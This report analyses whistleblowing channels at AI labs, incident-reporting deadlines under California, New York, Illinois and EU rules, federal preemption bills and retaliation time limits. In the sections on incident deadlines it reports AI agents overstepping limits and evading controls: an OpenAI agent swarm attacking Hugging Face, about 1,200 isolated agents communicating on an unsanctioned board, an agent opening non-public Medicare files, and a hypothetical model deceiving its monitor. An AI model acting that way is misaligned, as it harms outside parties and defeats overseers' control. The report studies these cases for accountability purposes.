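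Under one version of Anthropic's reporting policy, staff can report to more than one recipient, including the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who doesn't report to him. Anthropic commits to investigating promptly, correcting any noncompliance it confirms, and documenting both the report and its findings. The board receives quarterly updates on all reports, including unsubstantiated ones. If Anthropic substantiates a report and finds a material safety risk, it will notify the board promptly and may also tell the public.

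The RSP gives no timeframe for an investigation beyond "promptly." The Future of Life Institute checked Anthropic's revised reporting policy for a 7-day acknowledgement and a 3-month deadline for feedback, and gave the company no points for either. If Anthropic is a large frontier developer under SB 53, covered employees still have a legal right to monthly updates, but research partners who use the channel do not.

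The RSP also gives the Responsible Scaling Officer conflicting roles. He approves decisions to develop and deploy models, interprets the policy when its meaning is uncertain, and receives reports that Anthropic has broken it. Suppose he has approved an assessment that a new model is below a danger threshold, but an employee believes the model has crossed it. If she reports this to him, she is asking him to interpret the policy and find that his own decision was wrong.

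The arrangement has advantages. The officer knows the RSP better than almost anyone, and if a report convinces him, he can refuse to approve a deployment, which an outside investigator could not do. He may be the best person to receive a report about a mistake by a team below him.

Anthropic has two safeguards for reports that the officer shouldn't handle. Employees can report to another executive instead, and Anthropic promises that a report about the officer's own conduct will reach at least one member of the board. An employee might not realise that this promise covers her report, because she may think of it as a complaint about a model rather than about the person who approved it. The value of reporting to another executive depends on who that executive is. The chief executive and the officer together make the final decision on Anthropic's risk assessments, so an executive who answers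 to the chief executive isn't independent of that decision either. The alternative recipient in the December version was the president, Daniela Amodei, who is the chief executive's sister.

Anthropic also plans to have outside reviewers check about once a year whether it has kept the RSP's main procedural commitments. The reviewers could check whether the company investigated reports and told the board about them. They will not assess outcomes, so they could confirm that an investigation took place without considering whether it reached the right answer.

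### How anonymous messaging works, and how it fails

In a typical anonymous reporting system, the reporter submits her report through a website that an outside supplier runs for the company. She receives a case number and a password, which she uses to log in and answer questions from the company's investigators without revealing who she is. OpenAI says it has no access to metadata that would identify anyone who reports anonymously through its Integrity Line. OpenAI may ask the reporter for more information or a meeting, and she is free to refuse.

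The replies matter because a first report is often incomplete. OpenAI warns that it may not be able to investigate a report that is too vague, and an anonymous report can easily be too vague if the company has no way to ask questions. But the company can't reach a reporter who never logs in again, so she has to keep logging in, perhaps for months, to get the updates that SB 53 requires.

Reporting software can hide an employee's name and network address, but the content of her report can still identify her. Suppose five people have access to the logs of a cybersecurity evaluation, and one of them reports that somebody turned off the monitoring during a particular run. Anyone who reads the report and knows the team can narrow the source to at most five people. If two of them were on leave that week and a third was responsible for the run, only two likely sources remain. Her phrasing can also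 identify her, and so can the timing if she raised the same point in a meeting a few days earlier.

Details in a report help the investigator but also endanger the reporter. She can reduce the danger by pointing to records that more people can see, so that investigators find the problem without relying on her account. Investigators can help by requesting the logs of many runs rather than just the one she named. Three companies told the Future of Life Institute that the staff who handle reports may consult internal AI experts under safeguards that include hiding case details where necessary. Consulting an expert without such safeguards is risky because the person best able to judge the complaint often works beside the reporter.

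Sharing safety information with more employees also protects those who report anonymously. Anthropic commits to sharing its full, unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, and notes that they can raise concerns if they think the public version leaves out too much. If one of them did so anonymously, the company would have at least 200 possible authors. When a lab shares its safety evidence with only a few people, usually for good security reasons, reporting anonymously on that evidence is much harder.

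If somebody guesses or learns who a reporter is, confidentiality rules can still limit who else finds out. OpenAI limits information about reports to people who need to know it. In the European appendix to its policy, it also promises not to share a reporter's identity, or facts that could reveal it, beyond authorised staff without the reporter's explicit consent, unless the law requires it. As AIWI observes, the policy contains no such consent rule for employees elsewhere. That includes employees in California, where the company has its headquarters.

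### How the other labs compare

Most other labs have published much less, so outsiders depend on what the companies tell them. The Future of Life Institute scores their reporting systems on 29 items, each from 0 to 10, in five groups: channels, protection, investigation, governance of the system, and AI-specific provisions. It took most items from international guidance and the EU Directive. It bases the scores on public documents and the companies' answers to a survey, and gives 0 where it finds no information. The latest scores were published in July 2026 and use evidence up to 3 June. The table shows them beside the scores from the Winter 2025 edition.

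| Company | Overall, Winter 2025 | Overall, Summer 2026 | Investigation process, Summer 2026 | Main evidence in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4.7 | 5.7 | 3 | Published policy |
| Google | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5 | Survey answers |
| OpenAI | 4.8 | 5.4 | 6 | Published policy |
| Meta | 2.2 | 4.7 | 2 | Harassment policy and survey answers |
| xAI | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | Survey answers from 2025 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | Code of ethics |
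| Mistral | No score | 0.5 | 0 | Short public statement |
| DeepSeek | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0 | None |
| Z.ai | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0 | None |

The order of the top three means very little. The institute gave OpenAI 0 for anonymous two-way reporting, although OpenAI's policy describes it and the institute had given it 10 in the previous edition. With a 10, OpenAI's overall score would be about 5.6. Google's total also looks too low, because the institute gave it 10 on all four AI-specific items but printed their average as 9. Correcting this would raise Google to about 5.8, ahead of Anthropic.

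Some individual scores should also be read with care. OpenAI received full marks for acknowledging reports and giving feedback on time, but it promises those times only for reports of misconduct. It also received 10 for having a separate channel for reports about senior executives, while AIWI found no explicit commitment to a separate process in the same policy. Anthropic received 0 for that item, despite its arrangements for reports about its Responsible Scaling Officer. The disagreement over OpenAI is more surprising because the institute acknowledges AIWI's support for its research on the quality of these policies.

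Google DeepMind has no public whistleblowing policy of its own. Its staff come under Google's code of conduct, which describes reporting channels for employees and outside workers and forbids retaliation. The rest of Google's score depends largely on what the company told the institute. On that basis, it scored highest of all the companies on the independence of the person who receives reports (8 out of 10) and was the only one to get any points for letting whistleblowers appeal (5 out of 10). Employees can't verify what Google told the institute unless the company shows them the policy. The institute says it can't verify companies' claims either and has to assume that their official reports are truthful.

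Disclosure probably explains much of Meta's rise from 2.2 to 4.7. Fortune (2025) reported in December that Meta was the only one of five American companies that didn't answer the survey, and a company that doesn't answer gets 0 on anything its public documents don't cover. Meta answered in 2026, and its score for AI-specific provisions went from 0 to 8. Yet it told the institute that it was still developing its procedure for reporting AI risks and breaches of its safety framework, so some of those points may be for a channel that didn't exist yet. All reports under the planned procedure would ultimately go to an internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. An officer responsible for building AI models would have a conflict of interest similar to that of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer.

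xAI moved the other way on disclosure. It didn't answer the 2026 survey, so its score rests on what it said in 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI has stated that employees have protections that let them tell government agencies about imminent threats to public safety, but it hasn't published the policy behind that statement. Alibaba has a code of ethics under which employees report to a compliance officer. Mistral has stated that it has a formal whistleblower policy and an anonymous channel, but has not made the policy public. The institute found no public policy at DeepSeek or Z.ai, and Z.ai skipped the questions on the subject when it filled in the survey.

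The Information reported that an unnamed company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies.

### Whether internal channels work

A well-written policy may still produce no useful reports, and there is little evidence on results. AIWI states that well-designed internal systems reduce misconduct and catch risks early. The best-known research behind such claims is a 2020 study by the accounting scholars Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch, who used NAVEX's hotline records for American public companies. They found that companies with more internal reports later faced fewer and smaller lawsuits and government fines.

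That finding should reassure a board worried by a rising number of reports, but it doesn't show that hotlines improve conduct. A company with honest managers may receive more reports because staff expect a fair hearing, and may break fewer laws for reasons unrelated to its hotline. Most corporate hotlines deal mainly with familiar problems such as harassment, theft and false accounts, where the investigator knows what a violation looks like. An investigator at an AI lab may have to decide whether an ambiguous test result indicates a danger that nobody has seen before. The study didn't measure how well internal channels handle such cases.

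Evidence from AI labs is weaker still. AIWI's survey of insiders can't show how many employees at any one lab don't know about the internal channel, though a company could find out by asking its staff. The Future of Life Institute describes good practice as an anonymous survey in which at least 70 per cent of employees agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear, but its evidence on the nine companies it grades includes no such survey. SB 53 should at least improve awareness, because it requires frontier developers either to display a notice of covered employees' rights at work at all times or to send them one each year and have them acknowledge it.

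The labs also have not published basic statistics on their reporting systems. Every company scored 0 for measuring outcomes, such as how long investigations take and how many reporters suffer retaliation. AIWI credits Anthropic as the first frontier lab to commit publicly to monitoring its system, and notes that Anthropic once informally shared some usage information in a review of the RSP with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Regular figures would let employees see whether people use the channel and whether reports have any effect. A small lab would need to present them carefully, because a statistic such as "one report about cybersecurity, not substantiated" might identify the person who made the report.

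A lack of public scandal doesn't show that a reporting channel works. The institute records no known retaliation cases at Anthropic since the summer of 2025, for example, but this could mean either that the channel resolves problems quietly or that nobody dares to use it.

### Choosing between an internal and an independent recipient

The strongest argument for reporting internally is speed. If an engineer notices that a model is running without its monitor, a colleague can switch the monitor on within minutes. An outside agency would first have to learn what the monitor does, and it might have no power to make the company act. Investigators inside the company can also read the logs and talk to the people who ran the test without negotiating over trade secrets. OpenAI similarly describes assessing safety concerns as a "high context" activity, best done in the course of ordinary work.

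Critics of internal channels doubt that a company will judge itself fairly, and they point to retaliation against people who use these channels. AIWI cites SEC figures in which 95 per cent of documented retaliation cases involved people who had first reported internally. It also quotes a warning from the National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group, that company lawyers who receive a complaint must act in the company's interest and have no obligation to pass it on to the government. The group generally advises insiders to avoid internal channels.

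The 95 per cent figure is less alarming than it sounds. An employer usually has to know or suspect who reported before it can retaliate, and it is much more likely to know if the person told her manager than if she wrote secretly to the SEC. Internal reporters would therefore make up most retaliation cases even if most companies treated them well. The figure can't measure the risk of reporting internally because it leaves out the people who did so and suffered nothing. It does show that a person who reports under her own name gives up the protection of secrecy, which is a good reason to get legal advice before reporting a serious matter, as AIWI recommends.

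AIWI suggests that insiders ask whether senior management is likely to be unaware of the problem, and whether the report fits the interests of the leadership or the business. This test is more useful than a general preference for one kind of recipient. A report about a missing monitor passes easily, because executives would want to know about it and gain nothing from leaving the monitor off. A complaint that executives released a model despite a bad test result fails both parts, because they already know and an investigation could force them to withdraw the model. In that case, the speed and context of internal reporting help little, because the people with the most context made the decision.

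A company can make the people who receive reports more independent of its executives while keeping the advantages of an internal channel. It could send reports about leadership decisions to non-executive directors and let them hire their own technical experts. Anthropic's rules for the outside organisations that review its risk reports offer a model. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal relationship with anyone there. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a role in appointing the company's directors, must also approve the reviewers. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets no such conditions for the people who receive reports of noncompliance.

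## Deadlines for companies to report AI incidents

California's SB 53 has set deadlines for companies' incident reports since January 2026, and New York and Illinois will follow on 1 January 2027. The EU has one set of deadlines for the most capable general-purpose models and another for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants.

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident almost word for word, but gives companies 72 hours to report instead of 15 days. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as modelled largely on SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Carahsoft, which sells technology to governments, gives the Illinois deadline as 72 hours from learning of the incident. McDermott's *Illinois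 advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* says reports go to the state's attorney general and its emergency management agency.

In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies may sign to show that they comply, sets deadlines in days instead. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for lab staff published by METR, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories. Meta declined to sign and has to show compliance another way.

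| Rule | What starts the deadline | Recipient | Time limit | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, ordinary report | Discovery of a critical safety incident | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | $1 million per violation, for large frontier developers only |
| SB 53, imminent risk | Discovery that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | An appropriate authority, such as the police | 24 hours | As above |
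| RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | A determination that an incident has occurred, or knowledge of facts that support a reasonable belief that it has | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services; for imminent risk, an appropriate authority | 72 hours; 24 hours from discovery of an imminent risk | $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, for large frontier developers only |
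| Illinois SB 315, from 1 January 2027 | Learning of a critical safety incident | The attorney general and the emergency management agency; for imminent risk, an appropriate authority | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk | $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one |
| EU Code of Practice | Awareness that the company's model was involved in a serious incident | The European AI Office | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | None of its own; for breach of the AI Act, 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
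| AI Act, Article 73 | Awareness of a serious incident that involves a high-risk system | The market surveillance authority of the country where it occurred | 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement; 10 for a death; 15 otherwise | Set by national law |

Article 73 has little practical effect yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Article 73 also matters less to a lab that only builds general models than to a company that turns one into a hiring tool or a medical device.

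California and New York require every frontier developer to report incidents, but only large developers can be fined for failing to do so. A smaller developer that doesn't report an incident still breaks the law, so its employees can report the violation.

### What starts a deadline

A deadline could run from the day an incident occurs, the day the company discovers it, or the day the company has enough evidence to suspect it. None of these laws uses the day of occurrence. If one did, a company that discovered an incident two months later would already be in breach and might prefer not to report it.

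SB 53's reporting deadline runs from the discovery of an incident, but the law doesn't define discovery. This may not matter much for an incident such as a death after a loss of control. It matters more when a model deceives its developer, because the deception counts as an incident only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. A company could spend weeks deciding whether it does, then argue that it discovered the incident only when it decided.

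New York's wording largely prevents a company from extending its deadline by postponing the conclusion that an incident has occurred, because the 72 hours also run from when the company learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) treats this standard as one of the main differences between the two laws. The drafting is flawed, though, because the RAISE Act joins its two starting points with "or" and doesn't state that the earlier one prevails. Using the earlier one is the sensible reading, since the second starting point would otherwise have almost no effect, but a company could argue for the later date.

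Neither state law specifies whose knowledge counts as the company's. General American agency law usually treats a company as knowing what an employee learns about matters within her job. A security engineer's knowledge of a break-in would therefore probably count, while a recruiter's knowledge of a rumour about it probably would not.

The due date for a report can differ by weeks depending on when the company is considered to have discovered the incident. Suppose an engineer sees on 1 March 2027 that a model has deceived its monitoring system. She tells the head of incident response on 2 March, and a committee decides on 20 March that this was a critical safety incident. If the company discovered the incident on 2 March, its California report is due on 17 March. If it discovered the incident only when the committee decided, the report is due on 4 April. In New York, the report is due on 5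 March if what she told the head of incident response supports a reasonable belief that an incident occurred.

An internal report can therefore start the company's deadline, because it shows who was told about the incident, what they were told, and when. Until then, the company may be able to deny that anyone responsible knew. An anonymous hotline report should have the same effect, since the company receives the facts even if it doesn't know who sent them.

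The EU deadlines start when a company becomes aware of an incident. Under the Code of Practice, the company must also be aware that its own model was involved, so reading about an attack in the news doesn't start the deadline if the company has no reason to connect the attack with its model. Under Article 73, the provider's deadline can also start when a deployer, meaning an organisation that uses the system, becomes aware of the incident. A diagnostic software company's deadline could therefore start when a hospital using the software learns of an incident.

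### Incomplete first reports

California's law and the RAISE Act require the same few basic facts in a first report, including whether the incident involved internal use of a model. A company may amend its report if it learns more, so it does not have to finish its investigation before reporting.

A company also doesn't have to amend its report. If it reports on the third day that an intruder reached one server and finds on the tenth that the intruder reached 40, neither law's amendment clause requires it to correct what it said. Leaving the report uncorrected could still violate the separate ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but only if the risk was catastrophic.

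The Code of Practice has stricter rules on follow-up. According to Kodama and Chen, signatories must send an intermediate report at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports must cover the root cause, the chain of events and the corrective measures. Article 73 also lets a provider send an incomplete report first, followed by a complete one.

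### How a missed deadline helps a reporter

A company that misses a reporting deadline violates the law. In California, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code therefore protects any employee, covered or not, who tells a government agency that the company failed to report, if she has reasonable cause to believe it.

The route also avoids the 50-person threshold in some cases, since a loss of control that injures even one person is a critical safety incident. But the protection then applies only after someone has been hurt.

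The reporting deadline determines when an employee can disclose a missing report as a violation. During California's 15 days, a company that hasn't reported is not yet in violation, so an employee who discloses only the missing report isn't disclosing a violation. In the example above, the California violation begins on 18 March and the New York one as early as 5 March. An engineer in San Francisco might want to act on the earlier date, but it is open to argument whether Section 1102.5, which covers violations of a "state or federal statute", includes another state's statute. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections of its own, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison, but an employee in New York can use the state's general whistleblower law.

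The employee also has to know that the company didn't report, which is often the hardest part. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services will publish yearly summaries from January 2027, but they will contain only anonymized, aggregated information. New York will do the same from 2028. Neither law requires a company to tell its staff when it files a report, and a legal team might reasonably restrict that information to a few people.

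Reasonable cause doesn't require certainty. The engineer has good grounds if the head of incident response tells her that the company has decided not to report. Hearing nothing is weak evidence, because employees usually wouldn't hear about a report even if the company had filed one. A covered employee at a large developer can get more information by reporting the incident through the anonymous internal channel. The monthly update must describe the actions the company took in response, including any report to the state, but the first update may arrive two weeks after the deadline.

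An employee who suspects that her company failed to report an incident may currently have to accuse it of breaking the law to find out. Lawmakers could fix much of this problem, with little burden on the company, by requiring it to tell covered employees whether it has reported an incident they worked on, without giving them technical details.

### The Hugging Face attack and the Medicare portal

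Two incidents involving OpenAI in 2026 show how the deadlines apply to real events. The legal analysis of both is uncertain and doesn't establish that OpenAI broke a reporting rule.

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents they were. According to OpenAI's technical report, published in August, the company found on 20 July that a swarm of its agents had probably carried out the attack. OpenAI told the public the next day. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), drawing on Roll Call's reporting, adds that the agents used a model OpenAI had not released, in an internal evaluation that prompted models to attempt advanced hacking.

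SB 53 arguably requires OpenAI to report this incident to California, but the duty isn't clear. Three of the four events that the law makes reportable involve death, injury or catastrophe, and nobody has reported such harm in this case. The fourth is deception of the developer that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The law excludes evaluations designed to elicit such deception, but OpenAI designed this one to elicit hacking, so the exclusion doesn't clearly apply. METR's investigation in August found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board. This got around one of OpenAI's controls, but it's open to dispute whether it also deceived OpenAI or showed the required increase in risk.

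If OpenAI had a duty to report, its public statement did not fulfill it, because the law requires a report to the Office of Emergency Services. Those reports are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI sent one.

The second incident began in June 2026, when an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian Medicare portal. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, between 10 and 40 days later. SB 53 probably didn't require OpenAI to report the incident, because nobody has reported a death or injury and opening files without permission isn't in itself deception of OpenAI.

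The next table sets out the dates that each rule would have produced if it had applied.

| Rule | Hugging Face, counted from 20 July | Medicare portal, counted from 1 to 31 August | Did the rule apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, 15 days | 4 August | 16 August to 15 September | In force; arguable for Hugging Face, improbable for Medicare |
| RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315, 72 hours | 23 July | 4 August to 3 September | No, because neither law was in force |
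| Code of Practice, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | 25 July | 6 August to 5 September | Uncertain in both cases |

It is unclear whether the Code of Practice applied in either case, for different reasons. The AI Act's duties apply to models on the EU market, and the model in the Hugging Face attack was unreleased. For the Medicare files, it is unclear whether the intrusion was serious enough, or whether the EU rules cover a breach outside the EU. If they did apply, notice to the AI Office on 10 September would have been late, whichever day in August the deadline was counted from.

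None of these rules would have required OpenAI to tell the Australian government or Hugging Face, since the ordinary reports go to the regulator. Australia's Privacy Act places the duty to notify a data breach on the organisation that holds the information, which may not know that anyone has looked at it. A lab can comply with every incident-reporting law in the first table without telling the victim.

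The cases also show that a deadline based on knowledge can't start until the company knows about the incident. In the Medicare case, two months or more may have passed before OpenAI knew. In the Hugging Face case, it took about a week to connect the attack with its source. An employee could have shortened that week. If an engineer had read Hugging Face's notice on 16 July, recognised her own team's evaluation and shown the logs to somebody responsible for incidents, the reasonable-belief standard would have required a report by 19 July.

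### Short deadlines against long ones

A short deadline helps others act on the warning. If a model has broken into one company that hosts AI models, similar companies can check for the same intrusion, but only while the information is fresh. An early report also records the company's first account before its lawyers and executives have had time to agree on a more favorable one. A short deadline also gives employees an earlier date after which the company's failure to report is a violation.

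The argument for a long deadline is that early accounts are often wrong. Three days after an attack, a company may not know which model was responsible or whether the attack is over. The engineers who could answer are probably the ones containing it, and writing a report takes time away from that work. An agency that receives many hurried notices may also miss a serious one.

These objections are less persuasive against existing laws. Because California and New York ask for only a short description and accept amendments, a company can report within three days and admit what it doesn't know. The number of trivial notices depends far more on the definition of an incident than on the deadline. Almost nothing trivial could meet SB 53's definition, which requires a death, an injury, a catastrophe or a dangerous deception. If its deadline were shortened to 72 hours, the state would learn of the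 same incidents sooner and receive few extra notices. A law that required companies to report every escape from a test environment would need a more careful design, perhaps with a monthly list for minor cases.

A reasonable-belief standard may lead a cautious company to discourage staff from writing down their suspicions, since an internal message could start the 72-hour deadline. There is no evidence yet that labs would react this way to the RAISE Act. A law could reduce this risk by requiring regulators to count prompt reporting in a company's favour when they set penalties.

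The EU varies the deadline with the harm, which is sensible because 15 days is too long to wait for a report of a failing power grid. But it oddly gives companies 10 days to report a death and only 5 to report a cybersecurity breach. The better design is to require a brief notice within about three days of every serious incident, followed by a fuller report. No American state requires both the notice and the fuller report.

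The argument over California's 15-day deadline will matter less to the largest labs from January 2027, when the RAISE Act will require them to report incidents to New York within 72 hours. The act covers models that a company develops, deploys or operates even partly in New York, which should include any widely available chatbot. Once a San Francisco lab has prepared its New York report, it will gain little by waiting another 12 days to file in California.

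### Federal bills that would replace state deadlines

Congress has not enacted an AI incident-reporting law, but several proposals would create one, and the most prominent would also displace state rules. The proposals began with the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June 2026. It gave companies 15 days to report incidents. On 23 July, the two representatives introduced the draft's safety provisions separately as the FRONTIER Act, which shortened the deadline to 72 hours, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an advocate's analysis of the bill from the Canary Institute.

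The bill's list of incidents resembles SB 53's, but drops the injury requirement for two of them. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists unauthorised access to model weights and loss of control without mentioning harm. The Canary analysis infers that companies would have to report any model that breaks out of its test environment. On that reading, OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face attack by 23 July. The analysis recommends defining loss of control, which suggests that the present wording is ambiguous.

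Reports would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and state attorneys general could ask to receive them. Penalties would be up to $1 million per violation per day. A large developer that reported ten days late could owe up to $10 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million for one violation in California.

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in incident reporting, risk transparency and outside audits. Trahan's office lists existing state laws among the clause's targets, naming SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The bill contains no whistleblower protection, so the effect on whistleblowers could be serious. SB 53 protects covered employees who disclose violations of SB 53, but that protection would lose much of its value if the law's reporting duty disappeared. Employees in California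 could still use section 1102.5, which covers federal statutes. Workers in states without such a law would depend on Congress passing something like Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act.

The sponsors may no longer agree on this version. On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of a rewrite that would make the federal rules a minimum and let more protective state laws stand. Ten days later, Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted that the full text had not appeared. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would widen incident reporting and that Trahan might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not accepted the changes.

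Anthropic has circulated a draft bill, which Politico obtained in October. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, companies would have to report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department and maintain whistleblower protections, and the federal rules on incident reporting would override state ones. The 72-hour limit mentioned in press accounts would apply only to independent evaluators who find an imminent risk at a lab, not to companies reporting their own incidents.

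An Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters that the draft reflects a policy framework the company published earlier in the year, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the proposal put the company's business interests ahead of its safety concerns. For incident reporting, the main question is whether the federal duty would be at least as strict as the state duties it replaced.

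A third proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would give companies 15 days to report to the Department of Homeland Security. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face. The bill covers only systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents in "red-teaming or other structured testing", so it might not have covered the attack that preceded its introduction. The exclusion makes sense for a simulated attack that stays inside the test, but little sense once an agent has reached somebody else's servers.

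Supporters of a single federal rule argue that complying with many different rules is costly. Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association called for one national standard at a debate on 1 December, warning that conflicting state requirements burden smaller businesses most (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, replied that a three-year limit on state laws would be "a lifetime in AI". His own bill, which included a 15-day deadline for incidents, had died in the Utah Senate after the White House called it unfixable (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

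The cost argument is weaker for incident reports than for most AI rules because the three state laws use similar definitions, and a company could send nearly the same short report to each office. Congress also wouldn't need to override the California and New York laws for companies to follow a federal standard instead. Each state's office may designate a federal rule that is at least as strict as its own, and a company that follows that rule then satisfies the state's. New York, unlike California, requires the company to send the state a copy of the federal report at the same time. Under either law, a company that chooses this option and misses the federal deadline also breaks state law, so an employee would still have a state violation to report.

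In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a possible floor vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Democrats then won majorities in both chambers in the November elections and will take control in January. Lieu still wants his bill passed before this Congress ends. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects the new majorities to press for rules on frontier models, but considers the timing uncertain while a Republican holds the White House. Any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress opens on 3 January 2027 will have to start again. The New York and Illinois deadlines take effect two days earlier, on 1 January.

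## Deadlines for people who report, and the reports they exclude

People who notice a danger at a lab can mostly report it at any time. SB 53, New York's section 740, the EU Directive and the published policies of OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear to set a deadline for reporting. The U.S. Senate bill on AI whistleblowers, S. 1792, also protects disclosures however long ago the danger arose. But a reporter whose employer punishes her may have only weeks to file a retaliation complaint.

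A deadline for reporting a danger would directly exclude late reports. A deadline for filing a retaliation claim excludes only late claims, but it can still discourage reports. An engineer who learns from a lawyer that she would have just 30 days to file a claim has one more reason to keep quiet. Most people probably never look up the time limit before they raise a concern, so the more common harm is that they report, suffer retaliation and learn of the deadline after it has passed.

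### Time limits for retaliation complaints

In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) handles retaliation complaints under many federal laws, including several unrelated to workplace safety. OSHA's *How to File a Whistleblower Complaint* lists 25 of these laws. Seven give workers 30 days to file a complaint, one gives 60, three give 90 and fourteen give 180. Most of the 30-day limits are in environmental laws from the 1970s. Congress has usually chosen 180 days in more recent laws, and in 1992 it raised the limit for nuclear workers from 30 days to 180.

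The table shows the limits most likely to matter to someone at an AI lab.

| Law | Where the reporter complains | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Occupational Safety and Health Act, section 11(c) | OSHA | 30 days |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | OSHA, then federal court if there is no final decision within 180 days | 180 days from the retaliation, or from when the employee became aware of it |
| Dodd-Frank Act | Federal court | 6 years from the retaliation, or 3 years from when the reporter knew or should have known the key facts; never more than 10 years |
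| S. 1792, if enacted | Labor Department, then federal court if there is no final decision within 180 days | Apparently 90 days for the Labor Department; the same 6, 3 and 10 years as Dodd-Frank for the court |
| California, agency route | Labor Commissioner | 1 year |
| California's section 1102.5, court route | State court | Generally 3 years, but 1 year for a civil penalty |
| New York's section 740 | State court | 2 years |
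| UK Employment Rights Act 1996 | Employment tribunal | 3 months, which a 2025 act raises to 6 |

Several of these laws cover only part of what happens at a lab. Section 11(c), reproduced by J. J. Keller Compliance Network, protects people who use their rights under a workplace safety law. It would cover a complaint about unsafe wiring in a data centre, but probably not a warning that a model could help someone build a weapon. Sarbanes-Oxley covers reports of fraud against shareholders and breaches of securities rules. According to OSHA's *Whistleblower Statutes Summary Chart* (2024), it applies to public companies, their subsidiaries and their contractors, so it covers Google and Meta directly, but a privately held lab only in some circumstances.

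Dodd-Frank allows six years to sue for retaliation, but the Supreme Court held in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) that its retaliation rule protects only people who have reported to the SEC. Paul Somers, a vice-president at a property company, lost his job after telling senior managers about suspected securities violations. Dodd-Frank did not protect him because he had not told the SEC, and he had missed Sarbanes-Oxley's 180-day deadline.

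California's deadlines are more lenient. Workers have one year to file a complaint with the Labor Commissioner, with an extension allowed for good cause, according to Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024). The limit was six months until 2021, according to California Workplace Law Blog's *Governor Signs Legislation Extending Period to File a Discrimination or Retaliation Complaint* (2020). An employee can also sue without first complaining to an agency, as the law-firm guide *Labor Code § 1102.5, California's Whistleblower Retaliation Law* explains. If she misses the one-year limit, she may still be able to sue, according to the California Labor Commissioner's Office's *How to file a retaliation/discrimination complaint*. SB 53 sets no separate limit for suits under its retaliation rule, so the general three-year limit for claims based on a statute probably applies.

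The British limit of three months has been among the shortest. The Employment Rights Act 2025 doubles it to six months, but the government's timetable put that change no earlier than October 2026. Three months is the safer assumption for anyone unsure which limit applies. A claimant normally has to notify Acas, the public conciliation service, before she can go to a tribunal, and the time limit is paused while Acas tries to settle the dispute. She has only seven days from the end of her employment to ask the tribunal for interim relief, which, if granted, keeps her pay going until the hearing.

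Official figures don't readily show how many people lose retaliation claims by filing late. Published totals of dismissed complaints generally combine late claims with weak ones, and they cannot include people who never filed because they found out the deadline had passed.

### The short deadline inside S. 1792

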